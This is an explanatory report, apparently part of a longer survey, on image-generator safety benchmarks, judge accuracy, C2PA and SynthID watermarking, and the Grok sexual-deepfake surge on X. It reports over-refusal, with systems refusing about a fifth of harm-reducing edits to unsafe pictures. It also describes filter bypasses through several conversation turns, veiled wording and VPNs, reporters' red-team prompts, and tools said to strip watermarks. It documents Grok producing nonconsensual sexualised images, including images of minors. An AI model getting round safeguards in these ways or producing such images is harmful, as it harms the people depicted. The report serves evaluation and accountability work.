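T2ISafety measures fairness as 1 − H, where H is the same entropy measure as in OpenAI's bias tests, so 0 means equal shares. The models' gender scores ranged from 0.002 (a split of about 53 to 47) to 0.394 (about 85 to 15). GPT-4o's split of 79% men and 21% women would score 0.26.

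Pooling different prompts can hide strong stereotypes, as with OpenAI's entropy figures. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found men in 93% of pictures of stereotypically male professions and 22.5% of pictures of stereotypically female ones. An equal mix of the two groups would contain 58% men and score 0.02, which would be among the best results in T2ISafety.

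### Editing and conversation

Lee and colleagues tried to get the same forbidden result in each format, so that differences would come mainly from the format. The figures are the percentages of responses that the judges rated harmful.

| | One text prompt | Editing a picture | Combining two pictures | Four turns | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 5.5 to 12.7 |
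| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 to 36.4 |

The safeguards of both commercial systems weakened somewhat over several turns. The gap between the two companies is less certain, because the researchers made the starting pictures with Gemini's image model and discarded any item it refused. This removed some of the cases Gemini was most likely to catch, which probably made Gemini look worse.

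EditSafetyBench distinguishes the danger in a picture from the danger in the instruction to edit it. Yang and colleagues paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three asked the system to reduce harm, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three asked it to add or emphasise unsafe content.

Whether Gemini and GPT blocked an edit evidently depended much more on the instruction than on the picture. Gemini blocked 87% of the harmful instructions and GPT blocked 82%. When the instruction was neutral but the picture was unsafe, they blocked only 24% and 22%, respectively. For harmful instructions, the picture made almost no difference, as Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones.

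The researchers acknowledge that brightening a violent photograph is not always wrong, since a newspaper might need to do it. Both systems' refusal of about 20% of the harm-reducing edits to unsafe pictures is a clearer fault. They could refuse to help someone blur a victim's face before reporting a picture.

The systems distinguished unsafe pictures from safe ones better when the content was sexual. In that category, GPT allowed 15% of edits to unsafe pictures and 60% of edits to safe ones. In the hate category, it allowed 68% of edits to unsafe pictures and 66% of edits to safe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the long history of nudity filters.

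These percentages are based on very few sentences. GPT refused one of the three harmful instructions every time and allowed another in a third of trials, so different wording could have changed its overall score by many points.

### One picture under different rules

In EditSafetyBench, GPT allowed 70% of edits to unsafe political pictures, and Gemini allowed 35%. The benchmark takes its categories from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, under which pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests could count as political content. OpenAI now allows pictures of adult public figures, so some of the edits counted against GPT may comply with OpenAI's current rules, and Gemini's lower figure is not necessarily better.

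Written policies do not predict the results well either. In the researchers' survey, OpenAI's policy explicitly covers political content and Google's does not mention it, yet Gemini blocked more.

Cheng and colleagues treat the educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, so a provider that deliberately forbids it gets a worse over-refusal score. Yet for one system, FLUX1.1 Pro, their own judges rated the picture harmful for almost a quarter of the copyright prompts labeled harmless.

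Different rules about what counts as harmful also help explain why GPT-5's failure rate of 26% in UniSAFE is so much higher than the 3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o's images on red-team prompts. Lee and colleagues count threatening gestures with a weapon and unauthorised use of copyrighted characters as harmful, while OpenAI generally permits violence in fictional settings. The two tests also used different models and prompts, and the API may have left out the chat model's refusals.

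A benchmark could report two scores, one against a common standard and one against each company's own policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests whether automated judges can switch between policies in this way. The researchers had planned to edit safe pictures into harmful ones and harmful pictures into safe ones, but their editing tool, Nano Banana, would not produce explicitly harmful content.

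### How far the judges agree with people

T2ISafety scores its judge by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

ImageGuard scored 0.78 on toxicity, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the models had to name the right category as well as spot the harm, and Li and colleagues had trained ImageGuard on similar pictures with the same categories. On UnsafeBench, a collection by other researchers, its lead over GPT-4o was smaller, with scores of 0.68 and 0.56.

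UniSAFE's correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence of its judge's accuracy than it seems. The researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of model and task and compared 20 such averages, so errors on individual pictures could cancel out. A judge that is consistently too lenient could also still have a high correlation.

That leniency affects one of the paper's main findings, that models are less safe when producing pictures than text. On a scale from 0 to 3, the automated judges gave Gemini's pictures an average risk of 1.58 and its text 1.27. Human raters gave them 1.65 and 1.56, a much smaller gap. The automated judges had underrated the risk of the text. For GPT-5, human raters did find a clear difference, giving pictures 1.10 and text 0.76.

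Judges do better when they know what the user asked for. Peng and colleagues built a judge that matched human labels on edited pictures 93% of the time when it had a summary of the request, and 80% when it saw the picture alone. For example, an edit that makes a person look slightly injured is hard to notice without the request.

A much larger version of the judge labelled 31% of responses unsafe in context, compared with 23% for the smaller version. Both judged almost the same set of responses, across seven kinds of task. Differences of a few points between benchmarks with different judges therefore mean very little.

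How a judge model is prompted can matter as much as its size. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a general safety policy and 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful, and it flagged 63% of them. It flagged 91% when they asked it to check separately for relevant content, real harm and visual support for that harm. It flagged none of 200 harmless pictures with either prompt. Five dedicated safety detectors, shown only the pictures, flagged between 2% and 44% of the harmful ones.

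### Why FVH-Bench and OpenAI disagree

GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, refused 5.4% of requests in FVH-Bench. Of the pictures it produced, 94.6% scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they realised the requested harm, so about nine in ten requests led to such a picture. In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.0, the unsafe-shown rate was 0.9% in April and 1.6% in September.

Much of the gap must come from differences in the prompts. Zhu and colleagues requested only pictures with a harmful use, including fake credentials, simulated login screens and posters with dangerous medical advice. OpenAI's prompts covered nine types of content, and the model drew something harmless for about three quarters of the prompts.

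The judging criteria also differed. OpenAI's grader assessed whether a picture broke company policy, while Zhu and colleagues' judges received the prompt and a label for the intended harm, then rated how well the picture achieved it. A convincing hospital letter might comply with the policy but still be rated as highly effective at causing the intended harm.

Policy alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI's categories include nonviolent wrongdoing. Its grader may be missing some of these pictures, as GPT-5.4 did when using a general policy. In OpenAI's September figures, its checks let through a larger share of violations for wrongdoing than for any other type of content, which may reflect the same weakness. Having OpenAI's grader rate the pictures from FVH-Bench, and Zhu and colleagues' judges rate OpenAI's, would help settle the question.

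### How quickly the results age

When OVERT appeared in May 2025, OpenAI had already replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator. EditSafetyBench, published in November 2026, tested the original Nano Banana, released in August 2025. FVH-Bench included much newer models, but OpenAI had released Images 2.5 a month before the benchmark appeared.

Public prompts also become less useful over time because developers can train their models or adjust their filters on them. A better score may then mean only that the system handles those particular prompts better. Researchers could keep a random half of the prompts secret and publish scores for both halves after each release. If a system improved much more on the public half, its developer had probably tuned it to the benchmark, deliberately or not.

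Repeating a test need not cost much. Yang and colleagues spent about $560 to run all 5,940 items on four systems, and the slowest run took 29 hours. But they had no pictures to judge, and rating pictures would add the cost of the judges and of people to check the judges' work.

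## Marking generated images: C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark

Most of the tests so far measure what reaches the person who asked for a picture. But even a permitted picture can mislead other people if someone posts it as a photograph. OpenAI and Google mark the images their models make so that others can check where a picture came from. C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the image file, and SynthID is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels too faint to see.

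### A signed record in the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry group behind the C2PA metadata standard. When ChatGPT makes an image, OpenAI's software writes a record of which tool made it and when. The software then calculates a cryptographic hash of the image, a code that changes if any of the image data changes, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the record.

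A forger cannot produce a valid C2PA record in OpenAI's name without the secret key. But the record is easy to delete, because it is separate from the picture data and doesn't affect how the picture looks. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no record. Some websites also strip metadata from uploads. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) checked 200 AI-generated images collected from X and found that none had a C2PA record.

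### A pattern in the pixels

SynthID comes from Google DeepMind. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that work as a pair. An encoder adds a pattern to a finished picture, and a decoder judges whether a picture contains the pattern. During training, software crops, compresses, rotates or otherwise edits both marked and unmarked pictures before the decoder receives them, so the networks learn a pattern that withstands such edits. Training minimises the decoder's average error under the condition

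d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked one, d measures how different they look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε would make the pattern easier to detect but also easier to see.

The decoder gives each picture a score, and a picture counts as marked if its score is above a threshold. Google's engineers set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false positive rate, the share of unmarked pictures that the decoder wrongly flags.

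A company can use SynthID with any image generator because the encoder works on finished pictures. The watermark's pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy from one image to another. The pattern can carry a short message, for example to distinguish between companies that use the system. In SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, the message is 136 bits long.

### How the marks spread

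OpenAI began adding C2PA records to DALL·E 3 images in 2024 and later added them to GPT-4o's images, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). When OpenAI launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it announced an additional invisible watermark but did not name it. On 19 May, the company said it was putting SynthID in images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The unnamed watermark was probably SynthID, since Ali found SynthID in images posted from 25 April, four days after Images 2.0 launched. Images 2.5 kept both the C2PA records and the watermark.

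Google introduced SynthID in August 2023. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that anyone could upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made or edited it. Google has since extended these checks to Search and Chrome.

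### What a mark survives and what it proves

The table combines OpenAI's guidance with observations by the EBU, the European Broadcasting Union.

| What happens to the picture | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | survives | survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | lost | usually survives |
| Someone compresses or converts the file | often lost | survives light compression, but heavy compression can destroy it |
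| Someone crops the picture | depends on the editing program | survives light cropping, but heavy cropping can destroy it |
| Someone photographs the picture on a screen | lost | the EBU saw Google's detector miss one |

A mark is evidence of a picture's origin, but it doesn't show that the picture is false. OpenAI explains on its help page that a detected signal means one of its tools probably processed the picture, and that the signal doesn't show how much the tool changed. A politician could therefore upload a genuine but embarrassing photograph to ChatGPT, ask for a trivial edit and then mislead viewers by citing the watermark as evidence that the picture is fake.

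A missing mark does not show that a picture is real. The picture may come from a generator that does not mark its images, or it may have been made before marking began, or an edit may have destroyed the mark. Real photographs rarely have C2PA records either, although some camera makers and news organisations use the standard. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a tracker run by a news-industry standards body, found records on only 15 of 6,845 images collected from the web. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

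### Published error rates

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, using 30 kinds of edit. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the edits at their most severe.

| Edits | SynthID-O detected | Best rival detected |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, at greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
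| Several edits combined, at greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

SynthID-O missed about one marked picture in 5,000 after random edits and about one in 50 after the harshest combinations. The hidden message was more fragile, with 0.41% of its bits wrong after random edits, or about one wrong bit for every two messages. The test did not use error-correcting codes, which could repair some of these errors.

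These are the developer's own results for ordinary photographs. Gowal and colleagues say that logos, pixel art and pictures with large plain areas are harder to mark, and chatbot users make many of these. The tests also used everyday edits rather than deliberate attacks. An attacker can try to remove the mark by having another AI model redraw the picture, and the EBU reports that people have published tools they say remove SynthID. The researchers consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

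When few pictures carry a watermark, many flags could be wrong even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as with OpenAI's classifier for photographs of children. A platform that labels pictures automatically might therefore need a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more damaged watermarks.

Ali, at the Alan Turing Institute, ran an independent test of SynthID in OpenAI's images. The test included 200 real photographs from 2014 or earlier, so no modern AI tool could have edited them before their owners posted them. OpenAI's checker flagged none of them, which puts the false positive rate below 1.83% with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% would take several thousand photographs.

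The checker found SynthID in 36 of the 200 AI-generated images, all of them among the 55 posted from 25 April onward. The 65% detection rate for those 55 is not a fair estimate of recall, because users may have made some of the other 19 before OpenAI began marking images, and Ali could not verify that every image came from OpenAI's model.

Recent photographs can be harder to judge. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector. A phone or an app can apply AI edits without the user realising, so the denials do not prove that the detector was wrong.

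### When a chatbot reports the result

Google first gave the public access to SynthID checks through Gemini, which added another source of error. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. An earlier version showed her composed. According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the crying version. When asked again, it called the picture authentic and did not mention SynthID. On the third attempt, it said SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

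The reporters had no other way to read the watermark, so they could not tell which answer was correct. The second answer suggests that Gemini sometimes judged a picture without running the detector. Lead Stories (2026) reported a separate fault, in which Gemini confused the SynthID results of different checks within one chat. Google fixed that fault in July.

A dedicated detector avoids these mistakes. OpenAI has offered one since May. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google fully released its own on 7 October and that support for Apple's models will follow. Other companies have been slower. In August, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies and found them for only six. Only one of those detectors recognised every test image made with its own company's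 tool.

### Whether platforms show the marks

Few people will upload a picture to a detector before believing it, so marks are most useful if social platforms read them and add a visible label. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to do this. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts (33%).

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

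LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because they labelled images from only two of the three companies, according to an analysis by IPTC. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, which records the origin in a different metadata field. Pinterest reads both fields but could not interpret Google's more complex C2PA records, so it recognised only OpenAI's and Meta's files. Both platforms could fix this without better detection technology, by reading the formats that the three companies already use.

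### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

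*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that the EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable and robust as far as is technically feasible. It lists exemptions for tools that only assist with editing and do not substantially change the material, and for systems authorised by law to detect or prevent crime. The EU is still writing common technical standards, so companies do not yet know exactly how robust a mark must be.

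According to PPC Land, a voluntary code of practice requires at least two layers of marking, which OpenAI's combination of C2PA and SynthID appears to satisfy for images. OpenAI has signed the code, but its help page excludes API models it plans to retire soon, including GPT-Image 1, from its general promise to mark images.

The duty to mark images falls on the companies that provide generators, so it does not solve the problem of platforms that fail to show labels. Even if a provider marks every picture correctly, most viewers may never learn that the mark exists.

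### What marks can do about sexual deepfakes

Marks do not prevent the harm a sexual deepfake does to the person in it. Viewers who see an AI label know the picture is fake, but it still sexualises a real person without consent. An offender can also choose a generator that adds no marks. Because SynthID's encoder runs as a separate step after generation, someone who runs an open model at home can leave it out.

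Marking is more useful when the offender has used a mainstream chatbot. A platform that finds the watermark can label the picture or send it for review, even if the copy is a screenshot. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived in a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell after people screenshotted it and shared it across several platforms. This durability could also help someone show that an intimate picture is not a genuine photograph.

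OpenAI's marks identify the company's tools but not the user or the prompt, so police investigating an image would have to ask OpenAI to search its records. Gowal and colleagues describe a method that could help with such a search, in which a company stores a numerical summary of each generated picture for a limited time and looks for matches.

If a picture has no mark, investigators can use classifiers that look for other traces of AI generation. In Ali's test, Hive's commercial classifier caught 168 of the 200 AI-generated images and wrongly flagged none of the 200 real ones. Two free classifiers caught about 80% and 85% of the AI-generated images but wrongly flagged 11% and 19% of the real ones, and a third caught fewer than 10%. Requiring at least two of five methods (the four classifiers and SynthID) to flag a picture caught 183 of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged four real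 ones. That 2% false-positive rate may be low enough for choosing which pictures a person should examine, but it is too high for proving that a photograph is fake.

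## Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok's own account posted the sexualised pictures that spread on X around New Year 2026, so they could be traced without a watermark. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and by then also owned the social network X. Anyone on X could tag the chatbot in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask it to alter the picture. Grok posted the result publicly, often under the original post, whereas ChatGPT shows a picture only to the user who asked for it.

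### From an editing button to a partial ban

For months, people had been asking Grok to undress women. The Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that users had complained about it, and that one post on X in June 2025 got more than 27 million views. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, according to TechSpot.

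In late December, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images on the platform with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, dates the surge in use to 29 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From 31 December to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

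On 2 January, Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the pictures included minors in minimal clothing, apparently in breach of xAI's acceptable use policy. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account saying that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot runs the account, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI approved the wording.

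X then restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or 9 January, according to the Center. The number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X added technical blocks and said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

### Tests of the new limits

The January blocks worked best on Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues found that the account now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The blocks did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. xAI had announced a similar restriction for the app in places where such content is illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make the images in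 the app.

Nine Reuters reporters ran the most systematic check, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot to put the subjects in sexualised or humiliating poses, using invented stories in which the subject had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

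In a second batch on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). This rate was lower than in the first batch, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The 24 cases without a sexualised image across both batches are also hard to attribute to a safeguard. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In others, it gave an error message or no answer, or drew a different person.

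Reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same requests, and all three refused every one. This was an easy test, because the reporters stated that the subject did not consent. Real offenders have no reason to say so, and WIRED had found in December that other mainstream chatbots could also produce bikini deepfakes in response to simple requests. The comparison shows that Grok did worse than its rivals on this test, but not that the rivals were safe against a user who lies.

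A reporter from The Verge got similar results with photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok removed his clothing in the images free of charge in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. The website did not require an account. A filter aimed at requests about women would explain these results, but one reporter's results cannot establish that Grok had such a filter.

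In June 2026, five months after the blocks, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website. They showed celebrities and an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) identifies the politician as Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and says that only some of the images and videos were photorealistic. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it.

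Some of the deepfakes could have been made before the January blocks, in which case they would show that xAI had not removed older images from its site, rather than that its new filters had failed. However, InternetUA also reports that users had learned to get around the filters by using veiled descriptions instead of direct requests, and Clubic reports that guides to doing so circulated openly.

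Accounts of a later check disagree on whether X had reined in Grok. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found Grok still generating banned content in September. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, which covers investigations by the Canadian centre and the New York Times, concludes that X had reined in Grok but still could not stop users from posting abuse material.

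### How outsiders counted the images

OpenAI's unsafe-shown rates come from prompts that its staff chose. Because Grok's replies were public, outsiders could measure what share of the images it made for real users were violative. No system card reports this figure for any chatbot.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. The definition covered photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and images of sexual fluids. The Center then scaled up the result:

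estimated total = all images × (sexualised images in the sample ÷ 20,000).

Its published estimates imply a total of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample represents about 231. The 12,995 sexualised images in the sample therefore represent about 3.0 million, an average of 190 a minute over the 11 days.

The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 in total. A count of 101 from a random sample has a standard error of about √101, or 10, so the 95% range is about 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 in total. For the larger figure, the standard formula for a percentage gives a range of only 2.97 to 3.03 million.

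Mistakes by the AI tool matter more to the estimate of 3 million than sampling error does. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool, which does not show whether false alarms or misses were more common. The true number would be about 2.7 million if every mistake was a false alarm and about 3.3 million if every mistake was a miss. Either error would be around ten times the sampling error.

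The number for children, 23,000, has other weaknesses. Software picked out candidate images, and people then confirmed that each one clearly showed someone under 18. This removed false alarms but could not recover children the software had missed. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so they may have left out some of the worst images. Both problems would make the number too low. But the definition includes swimwear, so a court would not class all 23,000 images as CSAM.

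In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. He used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to describe the people in them. The model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

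That is 0.15% of his collection, less than a third of the Center's 0.5%, and sampling error cannot explain the difference. His collection stopped on 1 January, a week before the Center's. He does not describe it as a random sample, and he may have judged age or clothing more strictly. At his rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of this kind. The range of 19,000 to 28,000 therefore accounts only for sampling error, and a different period or definition could move the estimate well outside it.

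### Why the totals differ

Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 1.2 million fewer than the Center's total. They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to find which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Sexualised images of women made up 41% of the 525,000, and they applied that share to the 4.4 million posts.

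| Source | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | photorealistic people of any age or sex in sexual situations or revealing clothing | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41%, or 1.8 million |
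| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | people in minimal clothing | 53%, with no total |

The extra two days explain little of the difference, since 65% of 4.4 million is still almost 2.9 million. Leaving out men explains more, because women appeared in only 81% of the images with minimal clothing in Bouchaud's collection. If the same was true of the Center's sexualised images, sexualised images of women would make up about 53% of all images, which would close half of the gap between 65% and 41%.

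Different definitions probably explain the rest of the difference. The Center counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, while Conger and colleagues used a model to detect sexual content, which may not have flagged an ordinary beach picture. They also describe their estimate as conservative. The two results are therefore compatible.

Some early figures are much harder to compare. Indicator cites an estimate by the AI detection company Copyleaks of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, compared with the Center's average of 190. But Copyleaks counted only images that it observed in one stream and considered nonconsensual. The figure can't be converted into a total without knowing how much of Grok's output that stream contained.

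None of these counts includes images that people made in the Grok app or on its website and kept private. Conger and colleagues compare the number of Grok images on X with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is between still images, many of people in bikinis, and sexual videos.

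### What the counts leave out about consent

The Center did not see the prompts or the original photographs. It therefore could not tell whether an image was an edited photograph of a real woman or a picture of an invented one, whether the woman herself or a stranger had requested it, or whether the original photograph was already sexualised. The study does not measure how many of the 3 million images were nonconsensual, although the figure is often repeated as a count of nonconsensual images.

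Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the user who tagged Grok was not the original poster. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image, and common words in these requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". The 97.5% figure includes users who asked Grok ordinary questions, and the person who posts a photograph is not always the person in it. Still, few of the users requesting images can have been editing their own posts.

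The Guardian reported on a more direct study by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who examined about 500 posts. Nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, with clothing removed or added. This share can't be multiplied by 3 million to estimate the number of nonconsensual images, because the researcher counted requests rather than images, and the 500 posts may not be typical of everything that Grok made.

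The totals also don't measure how much harm each picture did. Indicator describes a photograph of a Holocaust survivor that Grok altered to add a swastika bikini, and that picture counts the same as one of a fictional model on a beach.

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. After X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open the image.

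Such studies depend on access that a company can restrict. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching the problem. X also sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Outsiders cannot take such a sample from ChatGPT or Gemini, which deliver pictures privately, so they cannot compare those chatbots' rates with Grok's 65%.

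### Common Sense Media's product test

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined Grok as a teenager would use it. The American non-profit, which reviews media and technology for families, tested the iPhone app, the website and the X account from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Its testers used free and paid accounts for ages 13 to 17, with the child setting, Kids Mode, on and off. In the app, some accounts gave a true age and others a false one.

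The website did not ask for the user's age, and the app accepted any date of birth. The image generator still produced sexualised pictures with Kids Mode on. A request for a "CEO" produced pictures of white men in suits, while a request for a "secretary" produced women in revealing clothing. Early versions of DALL·E 3 also produced suggestive pictures for harmless prompts, but the Grok tests used children's accounts.

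On 15 January, after X introduced new blocks, the testers found it "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes using a free account. Some users got round the blocks with less obvious wording. Others used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to avoid blocks that applied only in certain countries. Common Sense Media gave Grok its worst rating, "Unacceptable".

The assessment does not give the number of prompts or how often Grok complied, so it provides no failure rate. Common Sense Media also withheld the deepfakes produced in its testing, which protects the people in them but prevents readers from judging how serious they were. However, the testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks, reasoning that most teenagers would not know them, so the results show what an ordinary user could get with little effort.

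### What xAI and X replied

The companies mainly blamed users. An X spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In July 2026, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). When Oregon and Virginia sued in November over the images, X responded that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

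Someone who asks for a degrading picture of a colleague is responsible for the request. But asking Grok for a picture differs from uploading one, because an uploader already has the picture, whereas Grok's company generates it with its own software and publishes it from its own account. Punishing the user also happens only after the harm, which a refusal would have prevented.

A company that relies on the police to deter its users also needs to give the police enough information to find those users. According to Harrison Dupré, NCMEC complained that xAI almost always leaves out key information when it reports AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC found more than 90% of xAI's reports unusable.

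Musk suggested in January that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. But Grok also complied with plain requests. Bouchaud quotes one, "put her in a tiny black bikini", written under a post by a girl who appeared to be a teenager. Reuters reporters told Grok that their subjects did not consent and usually got the images they requested anyway.

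Musk also said he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok. The Center's figures do not directly contradict this, because its definition includes children in swimwear. But Bouchaud found that Grok had also carried out a sexually explicit request under the same girl's post. When Reuters asked xAI about its test, the company repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

### The Washington Post's account of the causes

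Musk left his government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues at the Post that he promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. It measured in detail how long people spent talking to Grok. The Post spoke to more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, some of them anonymously, and to people familiar with Musk's thinking. It also obtained internal documents. Musk, X and xAI did not respond to its detailed questions.

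xAI's rules on sexual material changed in the same period. The company had originally told several teams to skip such material when they reviewed data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer, a person who worked on the image generator had heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. It is one person's recollection, but it is close to the 82% that Reuters measured in January.

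Staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. xAI's own AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. That team was meant to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is limited evidence about xAI's image checks. A small group of senior staff handled other important safety work, and three of them announced their departures in early December, weeks before the surge.

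### Whether engagement goals caused the failure

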